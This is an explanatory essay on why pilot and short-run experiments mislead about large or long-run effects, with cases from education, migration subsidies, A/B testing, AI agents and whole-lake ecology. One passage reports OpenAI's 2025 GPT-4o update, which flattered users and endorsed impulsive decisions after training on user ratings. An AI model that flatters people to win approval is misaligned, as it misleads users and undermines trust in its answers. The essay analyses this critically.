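Sometimes the larger programme delivers less of the treatment. Early Head Start is a US programme of home visits to families with small children. When it expanded, visits to families at risk involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child. In Tennessee, Project Challenge gave the poorest school districts money to reduce class sizes, but the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25. Test scores did not improve, but hardly any pupils were in a small class, so this result is not evidence against small classes.

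Finally, a pilot may get its inputs cheaply. Keen graduate students will run an experiment in return for a good reference, but a national programme has to hire professionals. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore look at benefits and costs together. If a programme brings $300 of benefits for every $100 spent and its costs then triple, it will only break even, although its measured effect is the same. Costs can also fall. A programme to improve behaviour in American schools became cheaper per school once states had trained their own staff.

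### The same contract from two employers

A charity in Kenya had shown that extra teachers on fixed-term contracts could raise pupils' test scores, and in 2009 the government announced a national version. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether it mattered who employed the teachers. They put 192 public primary schools into matched groups of three and drew lots within each group to decide which school got no extra teacher, which got one through the charity World Vision, and which got one through the Ministry of Education. Both employers offered the same contracts, at $67 a month in most schools and $121 in the rest, while permanent teachers earned an average of $261.

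After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools with no extra teacher. In the ministry's schools the gain was about 0.02, which could easily have been chance.

This contrast appears only when Bold and colleagues adjust for scores before the programme, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools. A simple comparison of final scores gives gains of 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, which is hardly a difference. The adjustment seems right, since the researchers found no sign of a problem with the draw. But the adjusted gap is between 0.16 and 0.20 with a standard error just under 0.10, so it is only moderately strong evidence that the employer mattered.

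The ministry's schools received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay. Politics may have done more damage. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the ministry gave in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 the government made them permanent. Teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about whether the school will renew their contracts. Bold and colleagues found signs of this effect only among the ministry's teachers, and they call the explanation tentative.

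Their trial compared two employers while a large programme was under way around them. Each employer had only 64 schools, so the trial didn't compare a small programme with a large one, but the surrounding programme seems to have changed what one of the contracts meant. Pupils gained the most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where schools paid the higher salary and trained parents to oversee the teacher, although only 16 schools were meant to do both. The 18,000 national contracts were at first non-renewable, so a teacher could not earn another term by teaching well.

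### Smaller classes and newer teachers

Tennessee's Project STAR, which began in 1985, is the best-known experiment on class size. It randomly assigned 11,600 pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with an aide. Random assignment also kept small classes from systematically getting better or worse teachers. In *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, Krueger (1997) found that pupils gained about 4 percentile points in their first year in a small class, and about one more in each later year.

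California tried to repeat this success statewide in 1996. It paid schools to reduce classes from about 30 pupils to 20 in kindergarten through third grade, which cost more than $1 billion a year. Schools had to fill 25,000 new teaching posts within two years, and many new hires had no certificate or no experience. Some experienced teachers left poor neighbourhoods for new posts in richer ones.

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, separated the effect of smaller classes from that of inexperienced teachers. If the teachers were equally good, having ten fewer pupils in a class raised a school's average scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher rather than one with at least two years' experience lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. A child who moved into a smaller class but got a beginner instead of an experienced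 teacher would therefore have gained nothing on average. If this happened in a fifth of classes, the average gain in maths across the state would be 0.08 standard deviations. Most of the harm from inexperienced teachers came in the early years, because their share soon fell back to nearly its old level.

Smaller classes also changed who attended public schools. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimate that smaller classes drew in about 37,500 pupils who would otherwise have attended private schools. They also estimate that the smaller classes directly raised maths scores by 0.11 standard deviations, and that the change in pupils raised them by another 0.16. Part of the 0.16 reflects newcomers who already scored higher, but Gilraine and colleagues think that well over half came from the newcomers' influence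 on their classmates. The extra pupils raised running costs by 20 per cent, but including their effect still more than doubled the programme's ratio of benefits to costs.

California is therefore a less clear case of failure than it first appears. It had no statewide tests before the 1997–98 school year, so researchers have to compare schools, grades and years, and they disagree about the size of the benefit. But Tennessee's experiment was too small to cause a teacher shortage or attract private pupils, so nobody could have predicted either effect in California from its results.

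### Paying for journeys people had already planned

In northern Bangladesh, many poor families go hungry in the months before the harvest, when there is little farm work. In *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology*, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) offered randomly chosen households $8.50 to send someone away to work during these months. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that the share of households with a temporary migrant rose from 36 to 58 per cent. Household spending rose by 30 to 35 per cent, and each person ate 550 to 700 more calories a day.

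The charity Evidence Action expanded the idea into a programme called No Lean Season. In 2017, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues worked with the charity to test subsidies for more than 150,000 households (*Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, 2019). IGC, a research centre that works on growth in developing countries, reports that the expanded programme did not have the intended effect on migration and raised neither incomes nor consumption. However, in a preliminary paper, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) found that loan offers still raised migration by 12 percentage points at scale, less than half the increase of 25 to 40 points in the pilots.

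Mitchell and colleagues think the local staff offered loans to the wrong people. According to The Economist's *More is less*, many organisers seem to have had to sign up 450 migrants each, and the easiest people to sign up were those who already meant to travel. Suppose two organisers each sign up 450 people. Without the money, 150 of the first organiser's recruits would have stayed at home, but only 20 of the second's. Both organisers can report 450 migrants, and only a comparison group would show that the first caused 150 journeys and the second 20.

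GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* explains why the programme lost its place among the charity evaluator's nine top recommendations after the 2017 results. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* says the charity then closed the programme because of those results and operational problems after a break with its local partner. These events don't show that paying people to migrate is ineffective. The original payments may still have helped the people who needed them, but the larger organisation had trouble finding those people.

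### When the comparison group is affected too

A large programme can also affect people who are not in it. Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. If this happens through prices, wages or competition across a whole market, economists call it a general equilibrium effect.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French scheme that helped unemployed young graduates look for work. If the number of vacancies is fixed, an applicant who gets a job takes it from another. To measure this displacement, they randomised in two stages. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas, and within each group randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible jobseekers to be offered help: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They then drew lots within each area to decide who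 would get the offer.

Eight months later, jobseekers who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than other eligible jobseekers. But part of this gain appeared to come at the expense of the others, who did worse than similar people in areas without the scheme. This displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where graduates competed mainly with one another. The gains also faded soon, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the scheme had very little net benefit.

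*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found spillovers in the opposite direction in Kenya. A charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. The researchers randomly assigned groups of villages to have a high or low share of treated villages, then randomly chose which villages in each group to treat. The money amounted to more than 15 per cent of the local economy. Recipients spent much of it nearby, so local businesses earned more. Households that had received nothing also spent more, and prices hardly rose. The researchers estimated that each dollar given away increased local economic activity by about $2.50.

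Comparing treated with untreated people would have been misleading in both countries. Let Y(1, s) be the average outcome for treated people when a share s of their market is treated, and Y(0, s) the average outcome for untreated people in the same market. Y(0, 0) is the average outcome in a market without the programme.

simple comparison = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

effect on the treated = Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0)

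effect on everyone = s × Y(1, s) + (1 − s) × Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

Here are invented results for a jobs scheme and a cash programme that each treat half of the people in a market:

| | Jobs scheme: per cent with a stable job | Cash programme: monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Market without the programme | 20 | $100 |
| Treated people | 21 | $112 |
| Untreated people in the same market | 19 | $108 |
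| Simple comparison | 2 points | $4 |
| Effect on the treated | 1 point | $12 |
| Effect on everyone | 0 | $10 |

Simply comparing treated with untreated people makes the jobs scheme's benefit to those it helped look twice as large as it was, and hides the lack of any overall gain. It also misses two-thirds of the cash programme's benefit to recipients and all of their neighbours' gains. A larger sample would not correct either mistake, because the untreated people no longer show what would have happened without the programme.

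### One agent, then thousands

Some of these problems should affect agents less than social programmes. An identical copy of an agent can work at the thousandth site, whereas a programme that has already hired the best teachers must hire less skilled ones. Partly for this reason, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend using technology to deliver a programme wherever possible. But people still have to supervise the agents and check their work, and skilled supervisors may become as scarce as teachers did in California.

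A review queue shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose that the maintainers of a software project can review an average of ten patches a day and receive eight. If patches arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula for the average time from submission to decision is

time in days = 1 ÷ (patches reviewed per day − patches received per day)

At eight patches a day, a patch takes half a day to get through review. Adding one agent that submits a patch every ten days raises this to 0.53 days, which nobody would notice. Ten such agents raise it to a full day. With 20, the maintainers receive as many patches as they can review, and the backlog keeps growing. A pilot with one agent would give almost no warning of this. Comparing agents' patches with people's wouldn't help, because both wait in the same queue and would show the same waiting time even while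 the agents were making everyone wait longer.

Apple's reviewers could face the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues warn app stores to prepare for spam, because agents may soon submit apps in large numbers. Their single breathing-exercise app could not show how the reviewers would handle that many submissions.

Work on coding tools suggests that more coding activity may not produce much more finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Slow review could explain part of the gap between code and releases, and developers might also be splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Downloads may be limited by users' time, which doesn't increase when programmers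 write software faster.

Agents that trade can gain at one another's expense. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the extra money the stronger model earned as a seller came from the buyers. A company that measured only its own agent's profits would overestimate what everyone would gain from better agents.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a larger market, in which agents for 100 customers searched among agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants, asked for offers and paid. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible results for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. In such a market, a restaurant that bought a faster agent would win many orders,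 mostly from its rivals, but the advantage would disappear if every restaurant bought one. These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### Randomising how many agents there are

The French design would work for agents too. Suppose a company has 60 code repositories, each with its own reviewers. Researchers could randomly split the repositories into three groups of 20, with agents handling none of the tasks in the first group, a quarter in the second and three-quarters in the third. Within each repository in the second and third groups, they would randomly choose which tasks go to agents.

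Tasks done by people are the most informative part of this experiment. If these tasks take longer to get through review in repositories with many agents than in those with none, the agents are slowing people down. Comparing agents' tasks with people's tasks in the same repository shows how the two differ under the same conditions. The number of working features each repository releases shows whether the company gains overall.

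Precision depends mainly on the number of repositories. If average review times vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the difference between two groups of 20 repositories has a standard error of about 3.2 hours, however many tasks each repository handles. Repositories in different groups also must not affect each other. If one reviewer serves two repositories, a surge of patches in one will delay reviews in the other, so researchers should assign both to the same group.

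Apple's App Store cannot be separated in this way because it has a single review process. Researchers could vary the number of submissions from week to week, but a backlog from a busy week would carry over into a quiet one. They also could not justify burdening Apple's staff with hundreds of pointless apps. A simulated market is easier to study because researchers can run many copies of it. They could give fast agents to none, a quarter, half or all of the businesses in different copies of *Magentic Marketplace* and see at what point extra speed stops bringing in extra orders. The simulation could not show whether real restaurants would respond by cutting prices or hiring cooks, or whether their customers would order by phone instead.

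## Do short experiments predict long-run effects?

Restaurants would need weeks or months to hire cooks, and their customers might take just as long to start ordering by phone. Many experiments end before people have finished adjusting. Internet companies have studied this problem closely, because they constantly run randomised experiments on their users and can follow the same people for months.

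### How companies test a change

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits its users between the existing version of a product (A) and a version with one change (B). Each user normally stays in the same group throughout, and the company compares the groups on a measure such as revenue per user. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a search box on Microsoft's property site, in which the best design raised revenue by almost 10 per cent. But only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

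A test can also reward a change that makes the product worse. A fault in one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, showed people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the number of searches:

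searches per month = users × visits per user × searches per visit

Suppose people normally visit ten times a month and search twice per visit, for a total of 20 searches. If bad results raise searches per visit to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If people later get annoyed and visit only eight times, the total falls to 17.6. Bing's team therefore made visits per user a key part of its measure of success, and aimed to reduce searches per visit as long as people still found what they wanted.

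### Effects that fade and effects that grow

A novelty effect is a burst of interest that fades, as when people click on a new button to see what it does and then stop. A primacy effect is resistance that fades, as when experienced users are slow with a new menu until they learn it. In a daily plot of the difference between B and A, a novelty effect starts high and falls towards its lasting level, while a primacy effect starts low and rises. New users have no habits from the old version, so they should show neither. If a change raises clicks by 6 per cent among existing users and 2 per cent among new ones, and the increase among existing users then falls to 2 per cent, novelty is the likely explanation.

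*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, and clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent, but the difference in clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking in confusion because the button no longer took them to their email. Microsoft stopped the test early.

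Many apparent trends are only chance. Feature teams often plot the average effect so far, which swings widely at first and settles as data accumulate. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67 per cent chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95 per cent of estimates after three weeks. The estimate then drifts back towards zero, which an optimistic team may mistake for users coming to like the feature. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) adds that starting a test at a weekend can produce a pattern very much like a novelty effect. Plotting the effect by the number of days each user has been in the test has another problem, because only the keenest users reach the fifth day.

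Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction. This suggests that the direction of a short test's result usually holds, but only for the measure the test used. The Bing fault raised searches per user, but a company that wanted satisfied users would have been wrong to keep it.

### Users who learn slowly

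Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how people learn to ignore advertisements on Google's search page. Running a long test would not have isolated this learning, because extra advertisements also change the number of clicks immediately. That immediate effect shifts with the season and with other updates to the page, often by more than the effect of learning.

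Their first solution was to show both groups the same page after the test ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during the test. But this gives no result until the test ends, which may take months. So they added another group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who almost always saw the old version, and showed it the new version for that day only. If 5 per cent of this fresh group click on an advertisement, compared with 4.6 per cent of those who have had the new version for three months, the difference of 0.4 percentage points is learned blindness. The season cannot explain it, because both groups see the same version on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a simpler variant, in which some users get the new version a few weeks after others.

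In ten changes that Hohnhold and colleagues plotted, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

share of the final change reached by day t = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the number of days it takes to get halfway. If h were 30, a two-week test would capture only 28 per cent of the change, and a 90-day test 88 per cent. Google found strong learning on smartphones and cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years. It reports that this was good for both users and the business.

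Listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, took much longer to adjust. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that followed almost 35 million of them for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups got three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break. At first, 1 per cent more advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02 per cent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, and by the end of the trial it was 0.07 per cent. A test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

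The delay is probably partly because people rarely abandon a radio service after one irritating session. Goli and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the final fall in listening to people who did not listen in the last month, 42 per cent to fewer days of listening and only 18 per cent to less listening per day. A short test that measured the length of each session would have missed most of this fall.

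### Predicting the long run from short-run measures

Few researchers can wait 21 months, so many use a surrogate outcome, a short-run measure that stands in for the long-run one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer studies. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several such measures. The researcher first uses data on people whose long-run outcomes are already known to fit a formula that predicts later outcomes from early ones. The researcher then applies the formula to everyone in the new experiment and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

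Their example is a job-training experiment in California. A World Bank blog gives the prediction formula as

employment after nine years = a + b₁ × employment in quarter 1 + … + b₆ × employment in quarter 6

Data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-run effect on average employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate. But this was a fairly easy test because, according to the blog, the formula came from people who had received the training at one of the experiment's own sites. A researcher with a new treatment would have to rely on data about people who never received it.

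The key assumption is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. Suppose that in a search engine's past data, users were 2 percentage points more likely to stay for a year for each extra weekly search in their first month, because keen users search more. A fault like Bing's adds one search a week, so the index predicts that an extra 2 per cent of users will stay. But the bad results might drive away 5 per cent. Irritation makes users less loyal in a way that the search count does not capture, and the old data contain no faults from which to estimate this effect.

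*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases such as a rise in short-term engagement followed by a fall in long-term retention. The paradox can occur even when every effect of the treatment passes through the short-run measures, if a hidden trait influences both those measures and the long-run outcome. In job training, for example, motivation may help people find work early and separately help them keep it. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for such traits using indirect evidence, such as test scores from before the training. But they must still assume that the treatment has no direct effect on the long-run outcome, because nobody has yet observed the treatment and that outcome together.

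Adding more short-run measures makes the assumption easier to believe, although simple surrogates sometimes do well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, found that 14 days of data on an outcome at Netflix led to the same conclusion as measuring the effect on day 63 about 95 per cent of the time. But if nine in ten changes have no detectable effect, a method that always gave "no effect" as its result would be right 90 per cent of the time. The 14-day data identified only 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results by one count, and 65 per cent by another. Nine weeks is also short compared with Pandora's year.

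*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of people who run such tests, warns that an early measurement of an outcome may poorly predict its long-run value for new products and radical changes. Most AI agents are still new products or radical changes. Unlike a training course, which ends, an agent usually stays in use, so its users keep reacting to it after the experiment is over. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles such lasting changes by also predicting how the short-run measures will develop, which depends even more on past patterns continuing to hold.

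### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company released it anyway. On 27 April it changed the model's instructions in response to the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

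OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects that this and other changes together made the model too agreeable. Its A/B test used similar evidence, including ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

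That diagnosis is only partly convincing. The problem became obvious within three days of the release, so the lack of a longer test was probably not the main cause. Approval was a poor surrogate for what OpenAI wanted, and its release process did not test for flattery. Neither statement shows whether users would have grown tired of the praise or come to depend on it. Only a longer comparison could have shown that, and OpenAI had good reason not to run one.

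### Four clocks in a long agent study

If an agent does worse in its sixth month than in its first, at least four things may have changed. The people who deal with it adapt, as the staff in Project Vend did when they tired of haggling. Its memory fills with notes and old conversations. Its environment changes as prices move and companies redesign their websites. The model's supplier may also replace the model with another.

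Published evidence on drift in long runs comes mostly from single agents without a comparison group. The app-building agent that Kapoor and colleagues studied lost its login details but cut its own running costs, so an estimate of those costs from the early hours would have been off by a factor of more than ten. Their survey of similar studies found that agents with good scaffolds stay coherent over long coding tasks, but that agents manage tasks only a tenth to a hundredth as long when they have to operate a computer by sight. None of this shows how much of an agent's drift comes from its memory and how much from its surroundings.

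Suppose that a software company lets an agent answer customers' questions, and that the model stays the same for six months. At the start, the company randomly picks some customers to stay with human staff. In month six it moves some of these to the agent, which gives it a group of customers who are new to the agent but otherwise like the rest. It also runs copies of the agent with their notes deleted. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

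| Month | Customers' experience of the agent | Agent's notes | Questions resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 78% |
| 6 | None | None | 71% |
| 6 | None | Six months | 70% |
| 6 | Six months | None | 72% |
| 6 | Six months | Six months | 66% |

The first two rows differ only in the date, so the 7-point fall between them comes from the environment. Perhaps the software has become more complicated, in which case the human staff should also be resolving fewer questions. The notes lowered the result by 1 point with new customers but by 6 with experienced ones. This may be because regular customers had talked the agent into exceptions, which it then recorded. The remaining 5 points of the decline therefore come largely from the combination of customers and notes, and can't be cleanly divided between the two.

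Each group would need several copies of the agent that had built up their notes separately. Otherwise thousands of answers might reflect one unlucky entry in one set of notes.

The company could measure the effect of a new model by keeping the old one for a random half of its customers and giving both models the same notes. This works only while the supplier still offers the old model. The company could detect unannounced changes to a model by asking a fresh copy the same saved questions every week in a sandbox where nothing else changes.

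An AI agent's notes accumulate with each task, so researchers can simulate a year of them in a sandbox within days, but people's habits have to develop in real time. If customers close half the remaining gap to their new habits every two months, a study needs eight months to see 94 per cent of the change. A study of a business with busy and quiet seasons needs at least a year. Running a test for longer does not always make its estimate more precise. At Bing, the margin of error for visits per user hardly shrank as a test went on, because differences between users kept growing, and only adding more users helped.

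A new model might also arrive after four months, when customers were only three-quarters of the way to their new habits, so the full long-run effect of the old model would never occur. An estimate of the effect of keeping an agent through all its updates would be more useful to the company. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period by keeping a holdout group, which receives none of the changes under test. The software company could use the customers it left with human staff as its holdout group, if it was willing to keep paying those staff.

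## What did ecologists learn from bottles, ponds and whole lakes?

Experiments that end too soon have misled ecologists as well as internet companies, and many of those in ecology were also too small. Around 1970, ecologists disagreed about which nutrient was turning lakes green with algae. This overgrowth, called eutrophication, can kill fish. It happens when sewage, manure and fertiliser carry too many nutrients into the water, and detergents were then also a large source of phosphorus. Governments needed to know whether restricting phosphorus would help, or whether algae depended more on carbon or nitrogen.

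### Carbon or phosphorus?

The quickest test is to add nutrients to bottles of lake water and measure the algae after a few hours or days. Some of these tests suggested that algae were short of carbon. Schindler (2012) recalls in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* that people used such results as proof that controlling phosphorus would not work.

David Schindler and his colleagues tested the idea on whole small lakes in the Experimental Lakes Area of north-western Ontario (Schindler, 1974, *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes*). Lake 227 had only 2 to 3 per cent as much dissolved carbon as the lower Great Lakes, so if a carbon shortage could prevent algal blooms, it should have prevented one there. From 1969 the team added phosphorus and nitrogen but no carbon, and the lake turned green within weeks. Chlorophyll, the pigment ecologists use to measure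 algae, often exceeded 100 micrograms per litre, compared with 1 to 5 in untreated lakes nearby.

In 1973 the team divided Lake 226 at its narrow middle with a plastic curtain. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. Within two months algae covered the half with added phosphorus, while the other looked much as it had before.

Schindler and colleagues (2016) write that the choice of phosphorus controls in the 1970s rested on these experiments, a wide review of the evidence, and one well-documented case of a lake's recovery.

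### Why the bottles misled

A sealed bottle cuts algae off from the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose that a lake's water holds enough carbon for 10 units of algae and enough phosphorus for 100. In the bottle, growth stops at 10 units. Adding carbon restarts it and adding phosphorus does not, so carbon seems to be the cause of blooms. But in the open lake, the air might supply enough carbon for another 3 units a day. The algae would then reach 100 units after 30 days and stop only because the phosphorus had run out, so phosphorus would determine the bloom's final size even though carbon determined how fast it grew.

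The bottle test therefore correctly shows what is holding algae back this week. Schindler calls this the proximate limit and distinguishes it from the ultimate limit, which controls the amount of algae over years.

Bottles can mislead about nitrogen in the same way. Since 1990 researchers have added only phosphorus to Lake 227, yet Schindler says a standard bottle test there in midsummer would show an extreme shortage of nitrogen. Ecologists might then recommend cutting nitrogen pollution, even though the lake receives none. Some cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) can take nitrogen from the air. In any one year they supply only a small part of the nitrogen the algae need, but it is recycled within the lake and builds up over time. After 22 years without added nitrogen, the algae had not declined.

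Schindler cites an estimate that controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. However, his case against nitrogen controls is weaker than his case against the carbon theory. Lake 227 had received nitrogen for 21 years before 1990 and may have kept recycling some of it. He also acknowledges that no experiment that added only phosphorus from the start ran long enough to show the full response.

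### What enclosures leave out

Lake 223 shows how a treatment can harm an animal indirectly. Researchers began adding sulphuric acid to the lake in 1976 and, according to *Comparing Quantitative Methods for Analyzing Sediment DNA Records of Cyanobacteria*, lowered its pH from 6.7 to 5.1 (lower is more acidic) before they stopped in 1983. Schindler and colleagues reported in 1985 that the lake's trout grew thin, even though adult trout could survive in water that acidic. The trout were starving because the acid had wiped out important prey, including a small shrimp and the fathead minnow, at a pH as high as 5.8. A laboratory test that kept well-fed trout in acidic water would probably have missed this effect.

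Another lake ecologist, Stephen Carpenter, argued in 1996 that microcosms (small model ecosystems in bottles or tanks) become "irrelevant and diversionary" unless researchers combine them with field studies of a suitable size. In *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments* (1998), Schindler compared bottles and larger enclosures with whole lakes and concluded that small experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers". Such experiments have no room for some predators, end before slow-growing organisms respond, and cut off open water from the shore and surrounding land.

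Making an enclosure bigger does not always make it behave like the lake around it. One enclosure in Blelham Tarn, an English lake, held 10,000 cubic metres of water, about as much as four Olympic swimming pools. Its algae slowly declined compared with those in the lake, because the wall kept out nutrients washing off the land.

### The case for small experiments

In a comment on *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology*, Drenner and Mazumder (1999) replied that there was little evidence for Carpenter's claim that microcosms are disconnected from natural lakes. Schindler's early work partly supports them. Before his team divided Lake 226, it had put enclosures of 2 to 3 cubic metres in Lake 227 and found that algae did not bloom without phosphorus. The whole-lake experiment confirmed this result. Without it, ecologists would have found it hard to know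 whether to trust the enclosures or the bottle experiments that pointed to carbon.

Small systems can also closely resemble a lake for a while. In *Realism and Replicability of Lentic Freshwater Microcosms* (1985), tanks matched the natural water their contents came from for four to six weeks in two experiments, but less well in a third.

Spivak, Vanni and Mette (2011), in *Moving on up*, tested the effect of size directly. They added nitrogen and phosphorus to half of 48 containers and ponds, which held from 4 to 500,000 litres. Over seven days, the algae's response varied greatly from day to day but little with volume. Spivak and colleagues concluded that results from small experiments of this kind probably apply to larger bodies of water.

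Schindler's 2012 review criticises what is apparently this study, because a week is too short for nitrogen from the air to build up. That criticism is compatible with the experiment's result, which is good evidence that size matters little to the response in the first week. But over seven days, a large pond is no better than a tub for studying slow processes.

Most enclosure experiments last weeks or months. Petersen, Kemp and colleagues (2003), in *Multiscale Experiments in Coastal Ecology*, report a median duration of 49 days and a median volume of 1.7 cubic metres. They separate real effects of scale from artefacts of enclosure. Depth has a real effect, since shallow water behaves differently from deep water in both tanks and bays, so experiments with tanks of several depths can reveal something about bays. Organisms growing on a tank's walls are an artefact with no counterpart in open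 water, and researchers have to remove them or allow for them. Petersen and colleagues add that whole-lake experiments have a scaling problem too, because experimental lakes are usually much smaller and shallower than the waters people want to manage.

Small experiments may be the only kind possible for some questions. *Microcosm experiments can inform global ecological problems* defends using them to study problems such as climate change, where nobody can experiment on the whole system, and recommends developing theory alongside them.

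Experiments on climate change can still badly underestimate its effects. Wolkovich and colleagues (2012) compared long-term records of when plants flower and put out leaves with experiments that warmed small plots of land, using data on 1,634 species across four continents. For each degree of warming, the experiments underestimated the shift in flowering by a factor of 8.5 and the shift in leafing by a factor of four.

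Neither the length of the experiments nor the amount of heating seemed to explain the gap. The equipment may have contributed to the gap by shading the plants and drying the soil. But other things besides temperature may also have changed over the decades the records cover, so the plots may not account for all of the error.

### One lake, no replicate

Researchers can fill 48 containers in a day but can rarely manipulate that many lakes. In *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments* (1989), Carpenter calculated what an experiment would need to detect how predatory fish affect the growth of algae. His figures included five manipulated lakes, five reference lakes and a tenfold change in the mass of predators, lasting at least three to five years.

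Many studies have only one lake per treatment, which can lead researchers to make a statistical mistake that Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication in 1984. Suppose someone fertilises one lake, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples can show that the two lakes differ, but the lakes might have differed without the fertiliser. Analysing the samples as if they came from 100 separate lakes makes the evidence look far stronger than it is, like counting 300 runs of one model as 300 models. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of the 176 experiments he reviewed, and in nearly half of those that used statistical tests.

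Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, reply that an experiment without replicates is pseudoreplicated only if someone analyses it wrongly. Manipulating one lake can show whether that lake responded, but it does not measure how lakes in general respond.

The usual design adds a reference lake that nobody manipulates. Researchers measure both lakes for some time before and after the treatment and check whether the gap between them changes, as economists do in difference-in-differences studies. This keeps a constant difference between the lakes, or a hot summer that affects both equally, from biasing the result.

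The design cannot correct for something that happens to only one of the lakes. Carpenter and colleagues divided Long Lake with curtains, which unexpectedly changed the water flowing into its eastern part and made it browner. When they later fertilised that part, they could separate the effects of phosphorus, brown water and grazing by tiny animals only by also studying two other fertilised lakes with clearer water and different fish. They therefore suggest that if only a few lakes are available, it may be better to manipulate each one differently, to test competing explanations, than to repeat one treatment.

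The curtain dividing Lake 226 leaked several times, letting phosphorus into the half that was supposed to have none, and a forest fire added more. Other researchers later cited the algae in that half as evidence that nitrogen alone can cause a bloom. Schindler attributes the algae to the stray phosphorus.

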